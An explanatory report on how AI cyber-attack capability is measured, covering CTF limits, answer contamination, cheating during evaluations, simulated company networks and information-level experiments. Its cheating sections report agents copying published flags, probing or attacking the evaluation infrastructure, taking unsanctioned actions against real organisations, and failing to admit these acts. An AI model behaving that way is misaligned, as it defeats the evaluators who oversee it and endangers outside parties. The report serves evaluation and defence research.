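A solver who knows that a task is a CTF knows much more than the task's description contains. Some descriptions are only a sentence or two long, which can make these tasks look more like limited-information tests than they are.

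Knowing that a weakness exists affects how long it makes sense to keep trying. Suppose that one in ten real systems of some kind has an exploitable flaw, and that a thorough search finds such a flaw 70% of the time. If one such search finds nothing, the chance that the system has a flaw falls to about 3%, and a sensible attacker moves on. In a CTF the chance is still 100%, so CTFs reward persistence and don't test whether an agent can recognise a hopeless target.

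The solver also knows which system has the weakness. A real attacker may face a company with hundreds of machines, most of them of no use, and can spend much of the effort choosing between them. The files and wording of a task often narrow the search further. If a solver receives one encrypted file and the program that produced it, the weakness is almost certainly in the encryption.

Finally, a CTF solver can tell when it has succeeded, because flags usually have a distinctive format and the checking program confirms a correct one at once. Outside CTFs, an agent can easily report something as a serious flaw when it isn't one, as models did when AISI had them examine its own research platform. An agent that is poor at judging whether it is right would do badly at that kind of work but can still do well at CTFs, where wrong guesses usually carry little penalty.

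Most CTFs also leave out active defences. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a benchmark that added web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests, to tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required bypassing a firewall, though stronger models have appeared since.

Poor CTF results are still useful evidence that a model is unlikely to manage a whole intrusion, since it can't exploit a weakness even in a system it knows to be vulnerable. The strongest models now solve most of the tasks, so CTFs can no longer rule out that ability for them. Their high scores are evidence of technical skill, assuming they solved the tasks in the way the designers intended. But as Peng and colleagues argue, CTFs can't support conclusions about planning a complete attack in a changing network.

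### When the answer is already public

After a contest, participants often publish walkthroughs that explain how they solved each task and sometimes include the flag. Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI agent can benefit from these walkthroughs. One is contamination, where the model remembers a solution it saw during training, and the other is what they call cheating, where the agent finds the solution during the test.

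One study checked for contamination by comparing agents' results on old and live contest tasks. The old tasks came from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection covering 2017 to 2023. The live tasks came from five contests in 2025, which the agents entered before any solutions were public. Across three models and two scaffolds, the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Memorised solutions could explain the gap, but so could harder live tasks, and the comparison can't separate the two.

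In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the tasks the same but told the agent to rely on its own reasoning instead of anything it already knew about the particular task. Successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, a relative drop of 29%. If the instruction had no effect and the attempts were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10). It is also unclear whether a model can ignore what it has memorized when told to, or whether the instruction made it hold back legitimate knowledge too. Contamination could plausibly explain both results, but neither shows how large its effect is, and the models tested are now old.

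The evidence for looking up answers is much clearer because it appears in the logs. Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool and encouraged it to search, as human contestants do. Its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from a published source. Both percentages fit a total of 540 task-model pairs (180 tasks with three models), which would make the rise 62 extra solutions. Copied flags could account for nearly all of it.

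How much contamination matters for real attacks depends on what the model found or remembered. A flag from a 2018 contest is useless anywhere else, but a remembered technique may still work on a real system with the same flaw, and human attackers also rely on published methods. A contaminated result can't show that the model would have solved a new problem.

### Cheating during the test

AISI defines cheating more broadly, as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that is meant to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat in some cyber evaluations without being prompted to. Some models searched for answers online, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the software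 that ran the test.

In the most striking case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so it had no legitimate solution. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more. By contrast, NIST describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, and more capable models generally cheated on them more. The two findings may be compatible. A capable model can often complete a solvable task without cheating, but cheating is the only way to score on an impossible one, so a model that is better at finding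 shortcuts will cheat more often there.

Estimates of how often cheating affects scores vary widely. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the logs of its own Cybench tests for solutions that agents had found online. It reports such solutions in at least 0.3% of the logs and identifies only four instances, three with OpenAI's GPT-5 and one with its o3. Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts.

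Their study tested 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench. The models had web access and attempted each task once under each of three conditions: with no instruction about cheating, with an ordinary instruction not to cheat, and with a severe instruction that listed forbidden actions and warned that taking them would mean failure. This produced 1,518 records. The researchers analysed 1,495 of them, excluding one model's run under the ordinary instruction because it had stopped almost at once on most tasks.

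The audit had four stages. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each record for signs of cheating. A program then searched the same record for suspicious patterns, because the model tended to miss signs of cheating in records of more than 100 messages. Where the two disagreed, the model looked at the action again in context, and a person settled whatever remained unclear. The researchers did not separately test the model's accuracy as a judge, and it was also one of the 22 models in the study. The later stages reduce the risk of errors but don't remove it.

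| | No instruction | Ordinary instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model attempted to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed without signs of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes with signs of cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues' figure probably differs from NIST's for several reasons. They tested newer models and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also counted a search for a specific task's solution as cheating, even if the agent didn't find one. NIST counted only solutions that agents had obtained online, and divided by all its logs instead of only the successful ones.

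Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the solve rate, the share of tasks passed without signs of cheating. They say that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks without an instruction, but only 2 of them cleanly. With the ordinary instruction, clean passes rose from 2 to 9 for GPT-5.4 and from 8 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Both models had evidently been cheating on tasks that they could solve properly.

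The raw pass rate can therefore overstate what a model can do, while the solve rate can understate it when nothing discourages cheating. The solve rate with the ordinary instruction, 36.0%, may be a better estimate of ability. It is about 5 points below the uninstructed pass rate, whereas the uninstructed solve rate is about 15 points below. A developer worried about missing a dangerous capability would be mistaken to rely on the lowest figure, because an attacker's agent might cheat less or might have no published answer to find.

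Small differences between models in this study could be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about 4 of the 23 tasks for this reason alone. The changes for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 are larger.

### What evaluators can do about it

Irregular avoids the problem of published solutions by writing new tasks and keeping them private. Peng and colleagues describe another example, in which the security company XBOW commissioned penetration testing firms to write 104 original challenges. But outsiders can't inspect a private collection such as Irregular's Atomic Challenges for faults. Lee and colleagues were able to check the 210 public tasks in NYU CTF Bench, and they found faults in 26, including missing files.

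Live contests have new tasks and can be inspected afterwards. Lee and colleagues built a system that lets several agents enter a contest under a single team account. It passes on only the first correct flag for each task, so the agents have little effect on the human rankings. But every contest has different tasks, so models that enter different contests haven't taken the same test. Live contests are therefore better for checking whether a score on an older benchmark is believable than for tracking progress.

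An evaluator can also cut off the agent's internet access. This stops the agent from looking up answers, but not from remembering them or exploiting faults in the test software. It also removes a resource that real attackers have. Human contestants routinely search for techniques and documentation, and Lee and colleagues argue that an agent without web search can't show its full ability.

Leaving access open has risks beyond a wrong score. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. In October 2026, it described changes to make its test environment more secure and said there was more to do.

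Telling the model not to cheat takes almost no effort, and in Kouremetis and colleagues' study it didn't reduce the number of clean solutions. But under the severe instruction, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Cases of looking for answers online fell from 161 to 25, but cases of probing the test's own systems rose from 15 to 20, and seven models probed them that had not done so before.

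The remaining way to detect cheating is to read the test records. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* urges evaluators to look for cheating actively, but Kouremetis and colleagues found little evidence that developers do so for cyber tests. Four of the seven developers they studied publish information about cyber evaluations, and none of those four reports having checked the results for cheating.

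AISI reviews records by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. For its study of cheating, it also used a language-model monitor, which may have missed cases. Asking the tested model whether it cheated can't replace these checks, because models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempt, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

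Careful review takes time, which evaluators may not have when a developer is about to release a model. The review can also reveal so much cheating that little of the result is usable. AISI says this significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

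## Tests on simulated company networks

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task usually ends once the model has broken into one system and found the flag, when a real intrusion would only be beginning. To test what a model would do next, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where an attack can run from start to finish. AISI built one because even its expert CTFs test skills one at a time, while a real attack can chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks.

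### What a range adds

In a simulated network with many machines, an attacker has to choose where to spend effort, because most of the machines don't lead any further into the network. *AgentCyberRange*, built by researchers at Fudan University, includes services without known flaws to force this choice. It also limits which machines can contact each other, so an agent can't survey the whole network from its starting point and has to work out which machine gives access to the next.

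The stages also depend on one another. A password found on the first machine may be useless there but give access to the sixth several hours later. An agent has to notice that the password might be useful, write it down, and remember to try it when the right login page appears.

Mistakes also have longer-lasting effects on a range than in a CTF, where a wrong turn wastes some time. On a range, an agent may lock an account, crash a service it needed, or wrongly rule out the only machine that offered a way through, and the error affects everything it does afterwards. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or recover from their own errors.

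Ranges are slow to build, so evaluators have few of them. When AISI published its time horizons in 2026, it had a large collection of CTF tasks but only two ranges, so it left the ranges out of its estimates. Testing a model on a range shows in detail how it does on one network, but repeating the test doesn't show whether it would do as well on another. Yu and colleagues' trial, which used a single network, has the same limitation.

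### Counting steps and counting finishes

The Last Ones, one of AISI's two early ranges, simulates a corporate network and divides an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Each run is scored on how many steps the model completed and whether it completed all of them (end-to-end success). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

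Counting completed steps is most useful when models can't yet finish the attack, because it can show which of them got further. But the count treats all steps as equal, and completing 16 of 32 steps is not half the attack if the seventeenth is the hardest. It also requires a planned attack route. End-to-end success can be measured by checking only whether the model reached the final objective. It is also closer to what an attacker wants, although an attacker who gets stuck at step 22 may already have stolen a lot.

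The two scores can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of passing each of 32 steps, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing is:

0.97³² ≈ 0.38

An agent with a 97% chance of completing each step of a 32-step range would finish the range 38% of the time and complete about 20 steps on average. With 90% reliability per step it would finish 3% of the time, and with 99% it would finish 72% of the time. A model that goes from almost never finishing a range to usually finishing it may therefore have improved less at each step than the change suggests.

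Real steps aren't independent. An agent can often retry a step that went wrong. With a second, independent attempt at every step, its success rate per step would rise from 97% to 99.9%, and it would finish about 97% of the time. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a model that lacks one necessary skill will fail at the same place in nearly every run. An agent that always passes 31 of the steps and passes the other one 4% of the time also averages 97% per step, but it finishes only 4% of the time. Earlier steps affect later ones too, since a good map of the network helps with every later step, a false belief about it harms every later step, and tokens spent early are not available later.

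An average success rate of 97% per step is compatible with any rate of completing the attack between 4% and 97%. Evaluators can't calculate end-to-end success from the step average, so they have to run the whole attack.

Failures in AISI's tests may cluster at particular steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and would fail to finish any of ten runs only about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of ten runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which would predict finishing 46% of the time, but it finished 30% of the time. Both differences could be luck, but one or two hard steps in the second half of the attack would also explain them.

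### Scoring the difficulty of the attack itself

A step count would mean more if each step came with a measure of how hard it is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for this, which the designers of a scenario apply before any model attempts it. They score each step on five abilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance, deceiving people, and staying hidden. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human skill, so anything below 4 is within a newcomer's reach, and 7 or more needs an expert. The scores for one step then combine like this:

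step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

Here c₁ to c₅ are the five scores, and subtracting 4 ensures that a step needing only one ability gets that ability's score. The exponentials make the result depend mostly on the hardest ability, so a step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden comes to 3.2 overall. The same kind of formula combines the steps into a score for the scenario, and a sixth score, for planning, then adds at most two points.

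Under the formula, a long chain of easy steps scores as hard. A single step at 3.0 is easy, but 32 of them score 6.4, and a middling planning score of 5 would raise the total to 7.4, which is in the expert range. This fits the complaint that CTFs understate what an intrusion requires. However, the weight on planning is only Irregular's current best estimate, and what is hard for people may not be hard for a model, which doesn't get bored or lose its notes from fatigue.

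SOLVE+ also lets designers record how much information a test gives the attacker. One of its reconnaissance scales runs from 0, for a task that specifies the exact machine and service to attack, to 10, for a hardened target where almost nothing is apparent at first. Two scenarios with the same network would get different scores if only one provided a map of it.

### What ten runs can settle

After the April test, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It also tested GPT-5.5. The table gives the end-to-end results on The Last Ones and on AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower. The intervals were calculated for this report from the numbers of runs, using the exact binomial method.

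| Model | Range | Attacks finished | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models on The Last Ones. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 out of 10 would occur about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version. At up to 100 million tokens per run, that comparison could use up to about 8.4 billion tokens.

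One success in ten runs is enough to show that the model can complete the attack at least sometimes, which may be all an attacker needs if they can start again after a failure. If the true success rate is 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. On a real network, the attempts might not be independent, since a failed one can alert the owner.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The number of steps completed would therefore have been a misleading measure of its ability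 to attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish the range, and AISI points out that capability can jump like this without a new model release.

Both ranges were easy, which limits what we can conclude from these finishes. The networks were small and had almost no defences, the attacker already had access, and AISI had built in a route for the model to find.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

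AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for three OpenAI models. The range's designers used threat modelling, which means working through the ways an attacker might get in, and had security experts review the design. They did not plant a route to the objective. The accompanying technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a path through such a network by itself.

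A model on The Last Ones could rely on a weakness being there, as the solver of a CTF can. Zero Energy's designers did not plant a path through the network or know of one, so a success there means something different. A model may still have guessed that it had been given a solvable problem.

The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate use, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and software on each machine that detects and blocks malicious programs (endpoint protection).

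Each model started on an attacking machine with a connection to the network but no login for any company account. AISI told it only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network, so this is a limited-information test.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the objective | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
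| Median time to reach it | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median took almost three times as long. The fastest run made the headlines, including that of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

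Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute seems to have been struck most by their methods. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they met, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz quotes the technical report on this and adds that AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model that can find a planted route has little reason to do original research, which weakens that comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the network the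 Astra models solved is better evidence that the newer models have an ability the older one lacked, though AISI allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### How far twelve successes go

A record of 12 out of 12 doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would win 12 times in a row about 5% of the time:

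0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, the true success rate is above roughly 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes out of 11 give a lower limit of about 76%. The two models may be equally reliable, but the newer one was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 40% as much per success.

The 78% applies only to this network and set-up, and several features of the set-up made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A group of Windows protections that use virtualisation, including one that isolates stored login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines' latest software updates were from before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many real companies are further behind on updates, but one that kept its machines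 up to date might have fixed some of the flaws the models used.

Other features made the attack harder or could have worked either way. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker would. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, and none of the forgotten old systems that often let intruders in. It had no real users, so nobody could fall for a deceptive email. A small, tidy network offers an attacker fewer openings but takes less time to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, and notes that larger budgets, better scaffolds or a person steering the agent could improve on it.

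AISI did not measure uplift. The model's own success rate would again be a fair estimate of the uplift for a novice who could obtain the model without its safeguards, but nobody knows how much of that uplift a skilled professional team would get.

### A start from inside

The most important caveat is that an error in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services directly, though they still had no passwords. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first and work their way in from there.

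Security professionals call this assumed compromise, meaning that the test starts with the attacker already inside the network. Zero Energy therefore became a test of gaining privileges, moving between machines and reaching the objective, and it provides very little evidence about first access. An attack from outside requires getting in and then reaching the objective, and the 12 successes are evidence only about the second step. They don't show whether the model could get in half the time or only one time in twenty. If it reaches the objective 90% of the time once inside, the whole attack would succeed 45% of the time in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

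AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of the Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, partly because the results show a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The models devised the attack themselves. But if "end-to-end" includes getting in from outside, as it does in most descriptions of an intrusion, the misconfiguration means this range does not support that part of the claim.

According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Comparing the two success rates would give an estimate of the missing factor. If a model succeeded 30% of the time from outside and 90% of the time from the foothold, it would be getting in about a third of the time. The estimate would be rough, because a model that breaks in from outside will have learned about the network and may be on a different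 machine from the one AISI would have given it. The comparison would still show whether a company's outer defences were limiting the model's success.

### Two benchmarks with more networks

*AgentCyberRange* uses eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, so its results depend less on the quirks of any one network. A separate set of tasks covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Like the benchmark from *RangeFactory*, *AgentCyberRange* has three information levels. On the networks, the lowest level gives only the address of the entry point, the middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds specific known flaws and hints. For the web applications, the lowest level gives only the address, the middle level gives the pages that contain flaws, and the highest gives the type of each flaw.

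GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was the strongest of the six systems that the Fudan researchers tested. With the least information, it solved 31.7% of the network tasks and 16.1% of the web tasks. More concrete hints raised these rates to 46.3% and 33.0%. The web score roughly doubled while the network score rose by about half, so finding the flaws may have been a larger part of the difficulty on the web applications. Even with the hints, the system failed more than half of the tasks of each kind, so lack of information about the target was not its only problem. *AgentCyberRange* also reports that results varied from run to run and that long chains of steps broke down partway.

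These percentages are shares of tasks, and none of the systems came close to taking over everything. The Astra models have since overtaken the models tested here. Given the results on AISI's ranges, it would not be surprising if a model went from completing a third of the tasks to completing most of them.

The agents also found real flaws that were not on the researchers' list, including a previously unreported one in a popular program. This is good evidence of skill, but it makes scoring harder. An evaluator who counts only the expected flaws will give no credit for others, and an unexpected flaw may let the agent skip steps that the evaluator wanted to test. Checking whether the agent reached the final objective, as on Zero Energy, gives credit for attacks that use unexpected flaws, but the agent can still skip steps.

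Irregular's CyScenarioBench bases its scenarios on real incidents. The company identifies the attackers' decisions and constraints, turns them into an attack tree (a diagram of the alternative routes to a goal and what each one requires), and builds a new network around it. A test can then cover a single task, one branch of the tree, or a full campaign with several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, and how cautious they are depends on their jobs. In others, the model must find login details in a recording of a meeting. AISI's ranges have no users, so they leave out this part of real intrusions.

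Irregular doesn't specify in its description of the benchmark what the model is told at the start. It says that finding the weaknesses takes systematic searching, which suggests that the scenarios supply fairly little information. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check. It could publish each scenario's SOLVE+ reconnaissance score without revealing the scenario, which would let readers know how much of a model's score came from the briefing.

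Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, and concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, whereas AISI reports that it got through a hardened network, Zero Energy, every time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had some Windows protections off and an accidental way past the perimeter, so it was not fully hardened. Both findings would be true if the model can defeat good ordinary practice but not the best defences available. Testing it on Zero Energy with the missing protections restored would help settle this.

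### When nobody is defending

No person or AI system responded to the attacks on The Last Ones, Cooling Tower or Zero Energy. AISI notes that the two early ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, also had no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but nobody read its alerts, disconnected a machine or changed a password. Many security professionals would object that these tests leave out the main reason intrusions fail at well-run companies.

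The size of the effect depends on how quickly defenders notice. Suppose that in every hour of an attack there is a 5% chance that defenders detect and remove the intruder. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then finish about 11% of the time. One lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish 45% of the time, and one as short as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would finish 76% of the time. The two models look equally reliable when there is no defender, but with one, the faster model would be about four times as likely to finish, unless it is faster because it acts in ways that are easier to detect.

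An undefended range can't show how stealthily a model could attack, because an agent that faces no penalty for setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them. The agent might behave quite differently if told to stay hidden, but GPT-6 Astra's weak results on Irregular's evasion challenges suggest that this model would not stay hidden reliably. Some networks in *AgentCyberRange* contain honeypots (decoy machines that exist to catch intruders) and defences on individual machines. The agents altered their attacks to get past some of the defences, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have acted on. CyScenarioBench goes further by including monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does.

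A realistic human defender is harder to provide. RAND argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledges that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Evaluators would therefore have to specify the defender as carefully as an uplift trial specifies the attacker. An automated defender would behave the same way in every run, which would make models comparable, but beating it would not prove that a model could beat people.

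RAND also points out that defenders have AI. A test that gives a model only to the attacker doesn't measure how AI helps the defense, and better models may help defenders find the intruder sooner. In the illustration above, raising the hourly chance of detection from 5% to 15% would cut a 15.4-hour attack's chance of going undetected from 45% to 8%, which would more than cancel out the newer model's gain in speed.

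The lack of defenders in these ranges matters least for organisations that have nobody watching their networks. A small firm or local clinic may not read its security alerts until Monday morning, by which time an attack that began on Friday night could have run for 60 hours. An undefended range is a reasonable stand-in for such a network, and the largest remaining unknown is whether the language model can get in from outside. AISI has said that it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would let it measure what a model can do against organisations that do watch their networks.

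## Experiments that change how much the model is told

A model may fail to take over a simulated network because it lacks the skill to carry out the attack or because it never found what to attack. Researchers can separate these explanations by running the same model against the same targets and changing only what they tell it at the start. If it succeeds much more often when told more, not knowing the target was part of the difficulty.

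### RangeBench

RangeBench, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, applies this method to 1,148 simulated company networks. To build them, the researchers had AI agents attack 239 vulnerable systems one at a time and record what each attack required and what access it gave. Other agents then joined compatible systems into chains of three, where control of one makes it possible to attack the next. Jiang and colleagues kept only the networks on which an agent with step-by-step instructions could complete the whole chain. The final set has 287 different chains, each in four networks of different sizes.

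The models under test get one of three levels of information:

- **L0:** the address of the entry point, and the goal.
- **L1:** the same, plus the layout of the network.
- **L2:** the same as L1, plus the services running on the target machines, the known vulnerability in each, and any credentials the attack requires.

No level includes exploit code or instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested three Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Each model had one attempt at each network at each level, limited to one hour and 300 turns. The table shows how often the models completed the whole chain.

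| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | Gain from L0 to L1 | Gain from L1 to L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 4.7 points | 35.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 4.1 points | 26.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 3.6 points | 24.5 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 2.1 points | 16.9 points |

Telling the model the network's layout added only 2 to 5 percentage points. Telling it the services, vulnerabilities and credentials added 17 to 36 points, almost nine-tenths of the total gain for every model. One likely reason is that the layout shows which machines exist but not which are vulnerable. An agent that controls one machine can also often scan the network from there and work out much of the layout itself.

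Whether strong or weak models gained more depends on the measure. Between L0 and L2, Kimi-K3's success rate rose by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.6-Luna's by only 19, but GPT-5.6-Luna's rate rose fivefold and Kimi-K3's less than fourfold. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rose by a similar factor for all four models, between 5.8 and 6.9. The models ranked in the same order at all three levels, so an evaluator could have used any level to find the best of them, but estimates of how often an attack would succeed would have differed greatly between levels.

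### Where in the attack the information helped

Jiang and colleagues collected 4,393 runs of Kimi-K3 as possible training data and recorded how far each one got. Their results suggest that finding the way in is not an outsider's main problem. The middle row of this table is calculated from the other two.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised the entry machine | 46.3% | 52.5% | 73.7% |
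| Completed the chain, out of runs that compromised the entry machine | 32.6% | 37.9% | 75.6% |
| Completed the chain, out of all runs | 15.1% | 19.9% | 55.7% |

The extra information at L2 helped at both stages, but more once the model was inside. Overall success would have risen from 15% to about 24% if only the entry rate had improved, and to about 35% if only the success rate after entry had improved.

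Time may explain part of this, since a model that spent forty minutes finding the way in had only twenty left for the other two machines. Kimi-K3 also entered a different set of networks at L0 than at L2, so the later stages may not have been equally hard.

Even at L2, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) of the runs that compromised the entry machine failed to finish the attack. The models were told which machine to attack next and which flaw it had, so their remaining difficulty was carrying out the attack.

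### The size of the network

Each chain appears in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The extra machines are ordinary business systems that play no part in the attack. For every model, success at L2 was about 10 points lower in the largest networks than in the smallest. Kimi-K3, for example, fell from 60.8% to 50.2%. Models also made 51% to 74% more tool calls and took 71% to 84% longer in the largest networks.

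The one-hour limit may account for some of the drop in success. On the largest networks, the median run took 57 minutes for Kimi-K3 and 60 for GLM-5.2, so many runs must have been close to the limit. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6-Luna's success fell by just as many points even though its median run took only 35 minutes.

These figures probably understate how much size matters to an outsider. At L2 the model is told which machines are the targets and can ignore the rest. At L0 it has to inspect machines to find out which ones matter, so the same forty or so extra machines should hinder it more. Breaking down the L0 results by network size would test this.

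### How far the comparison can be trusted

L2 adds both credentials and information, so the results don't show which helped more. Jiang and colleagues could separate the two by adding a level with only the credentials and another with only the services and vulnerabilities. With one network size per chain, each new level would take just 287 runs per model. If the credentials provided most of the gain, the RangeBench results would be evidence about the effect of having stolen passwords more than the effect of knowing about the target.

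The vulnerabilities are also public. Each has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and may have been described in a model's training data. Naming the flaw could then prompt the model to retrieve an attack from that data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which limits what the gap between L1 and L2 can show. A description might help much less with a flaw that nobody had written about. In their trial with experienced testers, Yu and colleagues checked for a related problem by asking the model six questions about network details they had withheld, and it answered none correctly. That check works for an invented network, but it can't rule out that the training data covered public flaws.

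Each model had one attempt per network and level. With 1,148 networks, this is enough for a fairly precise average, but it can't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying.

Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains, not the 1,148 networks, as independent pieces of evidence, because the four versions of a chain share the same three flaws. Their deliberately cautious method gives a margin of 16 points for comparing two conditions on the same chains. All four gains from L1 to L2 exceed that margin, though GPT-5.6-Luna's gain of 16.9 points only just does. The gains from the layout and the effects of network size all fall well short of it.

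A less cautious calculation leaves it uncertain whether knowing the network layout helps. The standard error of Kimi-K3's 4.7-point gain would be about 1.6 points if the four versions of a chain counted as separate evidence, making chance an unlikely explanation, but about 3.2 points if they counted as one, in which case the gain could easily be luck. All four models improved, which makes a small real effect more likely than none, but they faced the same networks, so this is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

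Refusals also complicate the results because Jiang and colleagues count them as failures, along with runs in which the model stopped early. GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls at L2, while the other models made 138 or more, so it may have given up or refused on networks that it could have attacked. In its network tests, *AgentCyberRange* instead left 12 runs out of the success rate because Claude Opus 4.7 had stopped for safety reasons. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for estimating what a user would get from the released model, but excluding them gives a better estimate of what the model could do without its safeguards.

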